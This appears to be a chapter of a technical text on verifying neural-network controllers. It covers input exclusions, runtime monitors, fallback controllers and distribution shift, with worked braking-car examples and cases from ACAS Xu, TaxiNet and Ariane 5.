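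Otherwise, a ball around zero can exclude the densest inputs. Suppose, in one dimension, that the latent density is ½e^(−|z|) and F stretches the line tenfold where |z| is below 1 but not elsewhere. Inside that interval, the density of the resulting inputs is at most 0.05. Just outside it, the density is 0.18, and it stays above 0.05 until |z| reaches 2.3. The densest inputs therefore come from latent points with |z| between 1 and 2.3, and a ball of radius below 1 contains none of these points.

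VeriFlow keeps the factor constant by building F largely from additive layers. Such a layer splits its numbers into two groups, leaves the first unchanged, and adds to the second an amount computed from the first. Subtracting the same amount undoes the step. This shift doesn't change volume, so the determinant is 1. Other layers may rescale or mix the numbers, but they change volume by the same factor everywhere. The restriction may limit which distributions the model can learn, and Abu Zaid and colleagues know of no theorem showing that it can approximate every distribution.

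Researchers tested VeriFlow on 10-by-10-pixel images of digits with q = 0.01, so the search covered only the densest 1% of the modelled images. The counterexamples to a confidence property resembled the digits 7 and 8, whereas those found without the flow were noise. In a separate test, two tools proved within seconds that a classifier correctly labels part of the densest 1% of zeros. When the researchers enlarged the region, one tool reached its 200-second limit on a problem that the other solved in 20 milliseconds.

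These proofs left out more than 99% of the probability because the faster tool could not accept the shape of the full 1% ball. The excluded inputs contain nearly every genuine zero, so an engineer could not justify leaving them out as unlikely.

### Dense is not the same as typical

Abu Zaid and colleagues found that even within the densest 1%, solvers tended to choose extreme latent points, which often produced images unlike the training data. For example, suppose each of the 100 latent coordinates follows the density ½e^(−|z|). Their absolute values average 1, so they add up to about 100. The densest 1% contains the points where this sum is at most about 78, including those where one coordinate is 78 and all the others are zero. The chance that a given coordinate is that large is about 1 in 10³⁴, so the flow will have had no training near such a point.

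The corner still counts as dense because density is probability per unit of volume. Genuine inputs mostly have lower densities than the corner, but those densities cover vastly more volume. Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing a latent distribution with smaller distances. By the same calculation, the corner of the new 1% ball is at about 30 times the typical coordinate, down from 78. They still describe calibrating these sets as an open challenge.

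Density models can also assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. The effect persisted in flows with a constant volume factor, the kind that VeriFlow uses. A precondition based on such a model could admit house numbers while excluding some of the animals.

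How a quantity is expressed can change which inputs count as likely. Suppose closing speeds v are spread evenly between 0 and 45 m/s. If the data record each speed as a stopping distance, v²/10, low speeds become the densest, and the densest 99% leaves out speeds above 44.55 m/s. If the data record the same traffic in seconds per metre, 1/v, the densest 99% leaves out speeds below 0.45 m/s. An engineer who excludes inputs by density therefore has to justify how they are expressed as well as the data. The probability of a fixed event, such as "v exceeds 45 m/s", does not depend on that choice.

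### How much probability a proof leaves out

Suppose the model is perfect and a verifier proves the property for the densest 99% of inputs. The remaining 1% are genuine inputs, left out by construction. The proof supports the statement

P(failure) ≤ 1 − q

for a single input, which allows a failure rate of 1%. Leaving inputs out on these terms is legitimate if the safety case counts the whole excluded probability as possible failure. It is a mistake to treat the excluded inputs as if they had been shown to be harmless.

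One per cent is a lot for a controller that acts many times a second. At 30 images a second, 1,080 images an hour would fall outside the verified set. If the images were independent, a run of 50 steps would stay inside the set only about 60% of the time. Real images are not independent, which can make matters worse because a fog bank might put hundreds of consecutive images outside the set, and the car could leave the road in that time.

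Raising q helps only if data support the higher value. If none of n independent images falls in a set fixed in advance, an engineer can be 95% confident that the set's probability is below about 3/n. With 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 32 such images an hour. Showing that at most one image in 1,000 hours falls outside the verified set would take over 300 million independent images, all inside it.

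The images also have to represent actual use. Katz and colleagues sampled positions and headings evenly, which is sensible for training a generator, but an aircraft in service presumably spends most of its time near the centreline. Even representative images give the right probabilities only while conditions stay the same and nobody deliberately chooses the inputs.

If the generator draws impossible images, the verifier may report failures that never occur, which wastes time but does not make a proof unsafe. If it cannot draw a real scene, the proof leaves that scene out without warning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends that people check both the variation a generative model has learned and the counterexamples it produces. They can recognise bad images this way, but to find scenes the generator never draws, they need fresh photographs from outside the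 training set.

These methods are therefore more convincing for finding faults than for proving their absence. An engineer can inspect a plausible counterexample and reproduce the scene, even if the generator was crude. A proof applies only to inputs the generator can produce, and the generator's coverage is often worst where the controller is weakest. Parameshwaran and Wang trained the VAE and the controllers on the same data. If such data contain no snow, the controller has not been trained for snow, and the generator is unlikely to produce any for the verifier to test.

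### When the rare inputs are the dangerous ones

Inputs can be too rare to affect an average and still account for most accidents. Suppose the braking rule requires braking in one frame in a thousand. If verification covers only the densest 99% of traffic, the excluded 1% could contain all of those frames. A network that never brakes would then pass vacuously, because none of the inputs checked would require braking.

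Whether an exclusion is acceptable depends on the potential harm as well as the probability. Misreading a lane marking on an empty road may matter little at a rate of one in a million, while missing a pedestrian at the same rate may be unacceptable across a large fleet. An image's probability density doesn't measure this difference in harm. Engineers can list dangerous situations separately and verify the controller on them even if they are rare. For cameras, this means collecting or simulating images of wrong-way drivers and people crossing at night.

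VeriFlow can help with part of this, because the same balls can mark out unusual inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues searched a band near the outer edge of the distribution, covering 9% of it, and found odd-looking digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence. They left out the outermost 1% because the search needs a bounded region. Those images still need other protection, such as a runtime check that recognises them and hands over control.

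## Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor checks during operation whether the proof covers the current input. For the braking car's speed limit, the monitor only needs to compare the measured closing speed with 45 m/s. If the speed is higher, the monitor raises an alarm and a simpler fallback controller takes over. The engineer then has to show that the alarm comes early enough and that the fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.

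Camera images are harder to monitor, because no single comparison separates plausible images from implausible ones.

### A box around the training data

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) check values inside the network instead of checking the image. The network, which Audi developed, takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction the car should face there.

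Running the training images through the network gives the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer near the output. These two values define the neuron's interval, for example [−0.1, 0.6], and the intervals together form a box. A verifier then analyses only the later layers, for every combination of values in the box. In operation, a monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value leaves its interval.

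As long as the monitor raises no alarm, the proof applies to the current image, even if the training data contained nothing like it. This is an advantage over the image generators, which do not flag scenes they cannot produce.

The property still has to mention the road. To express "the road bends to the right", Cheng and colleagues trained a small recogniser that reads the same late layer. The verifier proved that no values in the box make the recogniser output "right-hand bend" while the main network steers far left. It could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and the researchers suspect that the network itself is at fault. If the recogniser misses a bend, the proof does not apply to that image, and the box monitor may give no alarm. For some other features, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the recogniser did little better than chance.

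A plain box was often too coarse for a proof. Suppose two neurons always have equal values in training, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is then always 0 in training, but the box also contains the pair (1, 0), which gives 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, and the monitor has to check that the differences stay within these bounds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes another refinement, which sorts the training data into clusters and puts a separate box around each. Smaller regions make the property easier to prove, but ordinary images fall outside them more often.

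### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only which neurons are active, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 binary digits. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the class the network chose by more digits than the engineer allows.

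Unlike a box, which limits each neuron's value separately, a pattern records which neurons are active together. It sets no upper limit on their values and treats 0.1 and 100 alike, so it would be a weak precondition for a proof, and the 2018 paper does not use it as one. An alarm in that paper means only that the decision has no close precedent in the training data.

In the experiments, raising the tolerance reduced false alarms but made the monitor miss more errors. The researchers tested a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. With no tolerance, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, of which 10.7% were misclassified. It therefore caught about 69% of the errors but raised false alarms on 6.8% of all images, which would be about two every second at 30 images a second. With a tolerance of two digits, the monitor flagged only 0.6% of the images and caught only 16% of the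 errors, but false alarms would come about once every eight seconds at the same rate.

On stop signs, the monitor flagged 33% of images with no tolerance. With a tolerance of three digits, it flagged 4.6%, and just over half of those were errors. All these tests used images similar to the training data, and changed conditions raise further problems.

### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

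Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the perception network out of the analysis and compute what the rest of the system needs from it. In their example, a network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller steers using these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of the right heading.

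They divide the aircraft's position and heading into ranges. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and heading left, straight or right. The tool assumes that the network can output any estimates in any order, then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them. Excluding those sequences gives the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning that it rules out no sequence unnecessarily.

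Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is now on the right, heading right. Another right turn would exceed the permitted angle, and continuing straight would take it off the taxiway, so the next estimate has to produce a left turn. The estimate "in the centre, heading right" is wrong about the position, but the monitor accepts it because it also produces a left turn.

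The monitor receives only the estimates, not the true position, so in effect it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning from the commands those estimates produced. This works in the model, where each command moves the aircraft by exactly one step. On a slippery taxiway, the real aircraft could drift away from the tracked position, and the monitor would then apply the wrong condition. The method replaces an assumption about images with one about how the aircraft moves, which is easier to test.

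The monitors are small. The coarsest has seven states, and a version that divides the distance into 101 ranges has 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. Alarms are more of a problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images and found that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates in their published model, the probability of an alarm within the first two estimates is already about 8%. All of these alarms are justified in the model, so a more lenient monitor would not help. The system aborts after an alarm, which may be acceptable on the ground but would not be in the air.

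Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022) learn a monitor from simulations. As Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan summarise it, the method treats the trained system as a black box, runs it in simulated scenarios and fits a decision tree that recognises when the system is outside its operational design domain (ODD). The method then tests the tree for errors and runs more simulations based on any it finds. The specification used in simulation may refer to events that the real system cannot observe.

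An ODD learned this way comes from the controller's successes and failures, much like a precondition fitted to counterexamples, but the monitor enforces it. Nobody has to claim that the excluded situations won't occur, provided the monitor recognises them and the fallback can handle them. The tree is not proved correct, and it can only be as good as the simulator.

### Combining uncertain monitors

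Some assumptions cannot be checked directly, such as whether a vehicle still moves the way its model predicts. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify the closed loop under explicit assumptions. They then give each assumption a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and combine the confidences into one number.

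A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches the facts: among all the moments when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold 80% of the time. Overconfidence is the dangerous kind of error, so Ruchkin and colleagues define the conservative calibration error (CCE) as

CCE = max over p of [ p − P(assumption holds | monitor outputs p) ]

If an assumption holds only 70% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.9, the CCE is at least 0.2. Underconfidence does not raise the CCE, because it only causes false alarms. The monitor is conservative if the CCE is zero or less. Before combining the monitors, the researchers adjust each one on recorded data and can penalise overconfidence more heavily.

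When safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest rule multiplies the monitors' confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A weighted average would fall between 0.8 and 0.9, which is too high, because two conditions can't both hold more often than the less likely one. Squaring the product gives a more cautious 0.52. Two other rules, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, need recordings of the monitors running together.

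Verification shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so a limit on the CCE for the assumptions is also a limit on the CCE for safety. The limit proved for the product is loose, however. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, a combined confidence of x guarantees only a probability of x² that both assumptions hold, so 0.9 guarantees 0.81. The proof also requires the two assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence.

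Ruchkin and colleagues tested the rules on two simulated systems. The first is a car with a weak engine that must roll back and forth to get up a hill within 110 steps. Its verification covers only certain starting positions and sensor errors, and only the less steep of two possible hills. The second is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, with a 33% chance that its fin jams. The table gives the results for predicting safety with the standard adjustment. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

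| Monitor or rule | Car: ranking | Car: CCE | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
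| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The product did better than either monitor alone on both systems. The Bayesian estimate ranked the vehicle's cases best but was the most overconfident on the car. Penalising overconfidence more heavily made the product conservative for the vehicle, with a CCE of −0.08, but the CCE for the car stayed at 0.18. The remaining overconfidence was in predictions above 90%, which an operator would be most inclined to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

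### Taking over in time

The Simplex architecture is the standard design for a fallback. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes it as an active controller that makes the decisions in normal operation and a verified backup that can override it. The active controller can be an unverified network, as long as the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

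Suppose the braking car's backup always brakes at the full 5 m/s². If the obstacle is a stationary queue, the backup is safe from any gap of at least v²/10. Now suppose the car is doing 60 m/s when its radar first detects the queue, at 330 m. The monitor raises the alarm at once because the car's speed is above 45 m/s, and the backup brakes immediately. The car still hits the queue at 17 m/s, because it needed 360 m to stop. By the time the monitor detected the excluded input, no controller that only brakes could have prevented the collision.

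Any delay makes this worse. If Δ seconds pass between the first sign of danger and full braking, and the car keeps its speed until then, the backup is safe only if

d ≥ vΔ + v²/10

Half a second at 60 m/s adds 30 m, so the car needs 390 m. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give the example of a perception system that processes 10 images a second and stops detecting an object. The car keeps moving towards the object until the monitor detects the failure. An engineer could reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for five suspicious images in a row, but that takes the same half second. Uber's test car in Tempe waited one second for a similar reason, in which a car at 39 mph travels 17 m.

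The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If the car and a wrong-way driver each travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is again 60 m/s, but braking can remove only half of it. The car stops after 90 m, and the other driver keeps coming. A backup that only brakes is therefore unsafe no matter how long the gap is. The backup would have to steer out of the way, or the safety argument would have to rely on the other driver.

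False alarms can be dangerous too, since full braking on a clear motorway may cause a rear-end collision. The backup's precondition must therefore include the traffic behind the car.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues' method looks ahead to give the backup more time. It uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. A further condition ensures that the system never moves from a non-negative state to a negative one, so the non-negative states form an invariant. The barrier function is often a trained neural network, so researchers have to verify that it meets these conditions.

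Doing this for the whole state space can take too long. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the conditions during operation, and only around the states the system could soon reach. At each reading, the monitor uses known limits on the commands to compute a region containing all those states. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier function along the part of its boundary within the region. If the check fails, the fallback takes over. The monitor requires no knowledge of how the controller works.

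If readings arrive every ε seconds and the fallback controller needs h seconds to bring the system to a safe state, the monitor must check the next 2ε + h seconds of possible behavior and finish each check in less than ε seconds. A car traveling at 45 m/s takes 9 seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². With ten readings a second, its monitor would have to check the next 9.2 seconds of possible motion in less than a tenth of a second.

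Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on one satellite approaching another, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when checking up to 20 seconds ahead. For one of the barrier functions, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. These times are encouraging, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and an average doesn't establish that. The researchers warn that checks take longer near the boundary, where the fallback may also react too late.

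Looking further ahead also produces more alarms. With a barrier function known to be faulty, the monitor flagged 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The faults it found were real, but some may have been in states that the satellite would never have entered.

### A lookup table as the fallback

ACAS Xu has an unusually good fallback in the lookup table that its networks compress. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the networks agree with the table in only about 57% to 70% of the states that require a manoeuvre, depending on the network. Averaging agreement over all states hides this weakness.

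In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the table, which Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a verifier checked whether every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. Where it could not confirm this, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system checks whether the current input falls in a stored box and uses the network only if it does not.

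The verification covered 304,000 boxes, all for one pair of aircraft speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, and the stored entries took up at most 162 kB.

This design avoids most of the problems that arise when a fallback controller takes over. The developers determine before the flight where the system should use the table, so there is no detection delay. Using the table unnecessarily takes only some extra memory. Since the network agrees with the table everywhere else, it cannot bring the aircraft into a situation that the table would have avoided. This guarantees only that the hybrid behaves like the table, so someone still has to show that the table is safe. Most learned controllers have no such reference to fall back on.

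Christensen and colleagues built open versions for two simplified systems, one for turn advisories and one for climb and descent advisories. They ran the networks on every grid point of the table and stored the points where the networks were wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of points in the first system and 97.77% in the second. The complete hybrids take up 4.8 and 223 MiB, while a version based only on tables needs at least 4 GiB of memory.

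The verification covered only grid points, so the system has to round each measurement to the nearest one before choosing an advisory. With the original tables, the system interpolates between points instead. The grid also covers less than the real operating range. In the second system, vertical speeds stop at 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard for the full system allows for 10,000. If an intruder descends at 10,000 feet per minute, the system treats it as descending at 6,000 and gives the advisory that is correct for that slower descent.

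### Capping an input

Clamping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one. In the braking car, an engineer could add a line of code that passes min(v, 45) to the network instead of v. The precondition v ≤ 45 would then hold for every input the network receives, whatever the car's actual speed, so a monitor on those inputs would never raise an alarm.

At a true closing speed of 60 m/s and a gap of 330 m, the network now receives (45, 330) and outputs max(0, 45 − 66) = 0, so the car still does not brake. The proof now covers every input to the network, but the clamp makes the car more dangerous at shorter distances. The network starts braking at 225 m instead of 300 m. If the car then slows at 5 m/s², it hits a stationary obstacle at 37 m/s instead of 24 m/s.

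The proof is correct, but, as with the faulty radar, the speed that the network receives is not the true one. To find the error, the specification has to compare the command with the true state. If c(x) is the clamped input, the verifier should check

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(c(x)))

where P includes every state that can occur and Q states what the command must be in the true state x. The state (60, 330) is then a counterexample again.

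Limiting a perception network's output causes the same difficulty. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that TaxiNet's estimates always lie within the safe range, but that the aircraft can still leave the taxiway.

Some clamps do satisfy the stricter specification. Suppose the car caps the gap at 200 m and leaves the speed alone, so that the network computes

u = max(0, v − min(d, 200)/5)

The subtracted term is never more than 40, so the network brakes at every closing speed above 40 m/s. At speeds up to 40 m/s, the rule applies only to gaps of up to 160 m. The cap does not change these gaps, so the original proof covers them. The braking rule now holds at every positive speed, so the 45 m/s limit is unnecessary.

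Capping the speed makes the situation look safer than it is. Capping the gap has the opposite effect and makes the ride less comfortable, because at 41 m/s the car would brake gently for an obstacle a kilometre away. The rule also requires only some braking, so showing that the car stops in time would still require a closed-loop proof.

If a system clamps an input, the monitor has to read the value before the clamp, because afterwards a car closing at 60 m/s and one closing at 45 m/s look the same.

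## Exclusions under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a controller receives in operation and those engineers used to build or test it. Winter can cause a shift, as can selling the braking car in a country with faster roads. The proof still holds because it covers every input in X, however often each one occurs, but the reasons for excluding other inputs may no longer apply.

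Exclusions based on number formats or geometry hold under any change in traffic or weather. They fail only if the equipment changes, for example if someone fits a radar that can report higher speeds. An inductive invariant still holds if some states become more or less frequent, but not if the physics changes, as it does on a wet road.

Exclusions based on operating conditions can fail without any change to the car. During repairs, a road authority may run both directions of a motorway on one carriageway. The road and perhaps the map are unchanged, but there is now oncoming traffic. Rarity is the most fragile reason for excluding an input, since it depends only on how often the input occurs. A monitor that compares the closing speed with 45 m/s works in any traffic, but one learned from data may not.

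### How much a shift can cost

Suppose a verifier has proved the property for every input in X. A violation then requires an input outside X, so

P_op(violation) ≤ P_op(x ∉ X)

where P_op is the probability in operation. Engineers have usually measured the right-hand side only under test conditions, as P_test(x ∉ X). The total variation distance, TV, connects the two. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs outside X are one such set, which gives

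P_op(x ∉ X) ≤ P_test(x ∉ X) + TV

Suppose the estimated probability that an input falls outside X is 0.0001 in tests. A controller that receives 10 inputs a second receives 36,000 an hour, of which an average of 3.6 would be excluded. If the operating distribution is at a distance of 0.01 from the test distribution, the probability could be as high as 0.0101, which would raise the average to about 364 an hour. Calculating these averages doesn't require the inputs to be independent.

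Almost all of the new figure comes from the shift. Even if the tested probability were zero, the limit would be 360 an hour, so further testing under the old conditions would hardly help.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the whole shift moves probability out of X, but heavier traffic at 20 m/s could change the distribution greatly without producing any closing speeds above 45 m/s. The bound is often useless for camera images. A new lens with a slight tint might produce only images that the old lens could not, and the distance between the two distributions would then be 1, even if the controller handled the tint perfectly.

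Where possible, it is better to measure the probability of leaving X directly on the new roads. For a speed limit, this means counting readings above 45 m/s. By the 3/n rule used earlier for rare images, showing that the probability is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent readings with none above the limit. Consecutive radar readings of the same car aren't independent.

A monitor and a fallback controller reduce the risk. Let m be the share of excluded inputs that the monitor misses, and r the share of alarms after which the fallback fails. Then

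P_op(violation) ≤ m · P_op(x ∉ X) + r · P_op(alarm)

With m at 1%, r at 0.1% and no false alarms, 3.6 excluded inputs an hour lead to at most one violation every 25 hours on average, and 364 an hour lead to at most four violations an hour. False alarms would increase both violation rates, because the fallback can also fail when it takes over unnecessarily.

This calculation keeps m and r fixed, but a shift can change both. Engineers measured m on the excluded inputs that arrived before the shift, and the new ones may be harder to recognise.

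### A limit argued for another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. That system's software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and relied on an exclusion that had been sound for that rocket.

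One instruction in that software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

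On Ariane 4, this code ran only during the first 40 seconds of flight, when the horizontal bias could not reach the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

The assumption that every input lies in the permitted set failed on Ariane 5. The conversion worked for any number that fits into 16 bits, but Ariane 5 produced a larger one. Successful Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the problem, because such a value was impossible on all of them. The shift bound would not have helped either, because the total variation distance is close to 1 if two rockets' trajectories have few states in common.

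The premise that the system responds safely to such an input was also false. The software detected the overflow and shut down the processor, as its specification required. Shutting down is reasonable after a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup can take over. But the backup unit ran the same software on the same flight and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. So r was 1 for this fault, even though two identical units may give a very low r for hardware faults.

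The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The calculation that overflowed had no use after lift-off, but it kept running because it had let Ariane 4 quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which had happened once, in 1989.

According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. The larger system simulations could also have exposed it, but they used a software model instead of the real unit. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the decision hard for outside reviewers to notice. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption about the values equipment supplies and checking it against the restrictions on that equipment's use. It also wanted reviewers to give justification documents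 the same attention as code. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to review all the flight software and test the unit's electronics on real trajectories.

### Shift caused by the controller itself

A controller can cause a distribution shift even if the roads and weather stay the same, because its commands affect which inputs it gets next. This matters most in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert from recordings.

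Suppose the recordings come from drivers who approach a stationary queue at 45 m/s and brake steadily from 300 m, slowing to 39 m/s by 225 m. The braking network only starts to brake at 225 m, so it is still travelling at 45 m/s there. The recordings contain no such state, but the network reaches it on every approach at 45 m/s. An engineer who relied on the recordings to exclude the state as too rare would be wrong about how often the controller reaches it.

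Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how such errors accumulate. Let ε be the network's average error rate on the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. Until its first mistake, the network visits the same states as the expert, so the chance of making a mistake at all is at most Tε. After that it may be in unfamiliar states and get every remaining step wrong, which makes at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

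T²ε

At 10 commands a second, a minute has 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.0001, a network whose mistakes had no effect on later inputs would make an average of 0.06 mistakes a minute. The bound allows 36, which is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite examples in which mistakes do grow with the square of the number of steps.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learned controller drive while the expert gives the correct command for each state it reaches. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. The extra cost then grows roughly in proportion to uTε, where ε is now an error rate on states the learned controllers reach, and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the car has drifted slightly in its lane, the expert can steer back and u is small. If it has missed the last chance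 to brake, the expert can't prevent the crash either, and DAgger may offer no improvement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

Some robot controllers carry out several commands per network call. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) mentions reducing compounding errors as a frequent argument for this design, since fewer calls mean fewer decisions. Ten commands per call would divide T by 10 and, at the same error rate per call, T²ε by 100. But a car moving at 45 m/s that issues 10 commands a second would then travel 45 m without reacting to a new measurement.

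Reachable sets and invariants already account for the states that the controller brings about, but an exclusion based on recordings does not. It needs new recordings made with the learned controller running the system, and more after each retraining.

### Recognising unusual inputs

If a shift introduces new kinds of image, a monitor has to recognise them. Engineers do this with out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs unlike the training data.

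A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. In their tutorial on runtime monitoring, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95. Such a classifier has to divide a total confidence of 1 among the ten digits, with no option for "none of these".

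Cheng and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by 3 before converting them to confidences, then rejected any input with a confidence below 0.6. This removed many of the clothing pictures while largely preserving performance on digits. They warn against relying on such a test, because clothing was the only kind of unusual input they tried. The same threshold may not work for letters of the alphabet, which look much more like digits.

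In theory, a detector trained only on ordinary inputs can't work in every case. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning fails in general when ordinary and unusual inputs overlap, and in some cases even when they don't. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the second result by showing that, even without overlap, any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries between ordinary and unusual inputs.

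Detection is learnable if ordinary and unusual inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. It never accepts an unusual input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without such a gap if the probability densities are smooth enough. In either case, the ordinary inputs must lie in a region of limited size for engineers to calculate in advance how many examples they need.

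These results explain why detectors can do well at telling digits from clothing and still have trouble with road images. Pictures of clothing look very different from pictures of digits, but fog thickens gradually, so there is no gap between clear and foggy images. It would also take an enormous number of examples to have one close to every ordinary image.

### Tests on runways and robots

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in landing images. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the operating limits, one checks the image's brightness and three other statistics against the training data, and one is a box monitor near the network's output. Without monitors, the network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. With all three,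 errors got through on 10.5% of images, but the monitors needlessly rejected another 31.1%.

They then corrupted the images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. In the heaviest fog, the image-statistics monitor missed 4% of the images on which the network erred, but it needlessly rejected two thirds of all images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors. The box monitor missed about 80% of the errors on normal images and 94% under the heaviest noise. These miss rates are for network errors, not inputs outside a verified set, but they show how much a miss rate can depend on the kind of shift. Dario and colleagues consider the rate of needless rejections too high for safety-critical use.

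Robot researchers report much better figures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for networks that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. For one such network, the monitor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one 99.1% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects over 97% of failures using only successful runs and a description of the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports 91% for a monitor that raises an alarm only if the camera image is unusual and the network's choice of action is very uncertain. Requiring both reduces false alarms, because robots can succeed in unfamiliar scenes.

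A failure detector that scores well under familiar conditions can score poorly when they change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector on a robot's familiar tasks, then tested it with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. With one of the two networks tested on a real robot, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of failures caught, was 0.41. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

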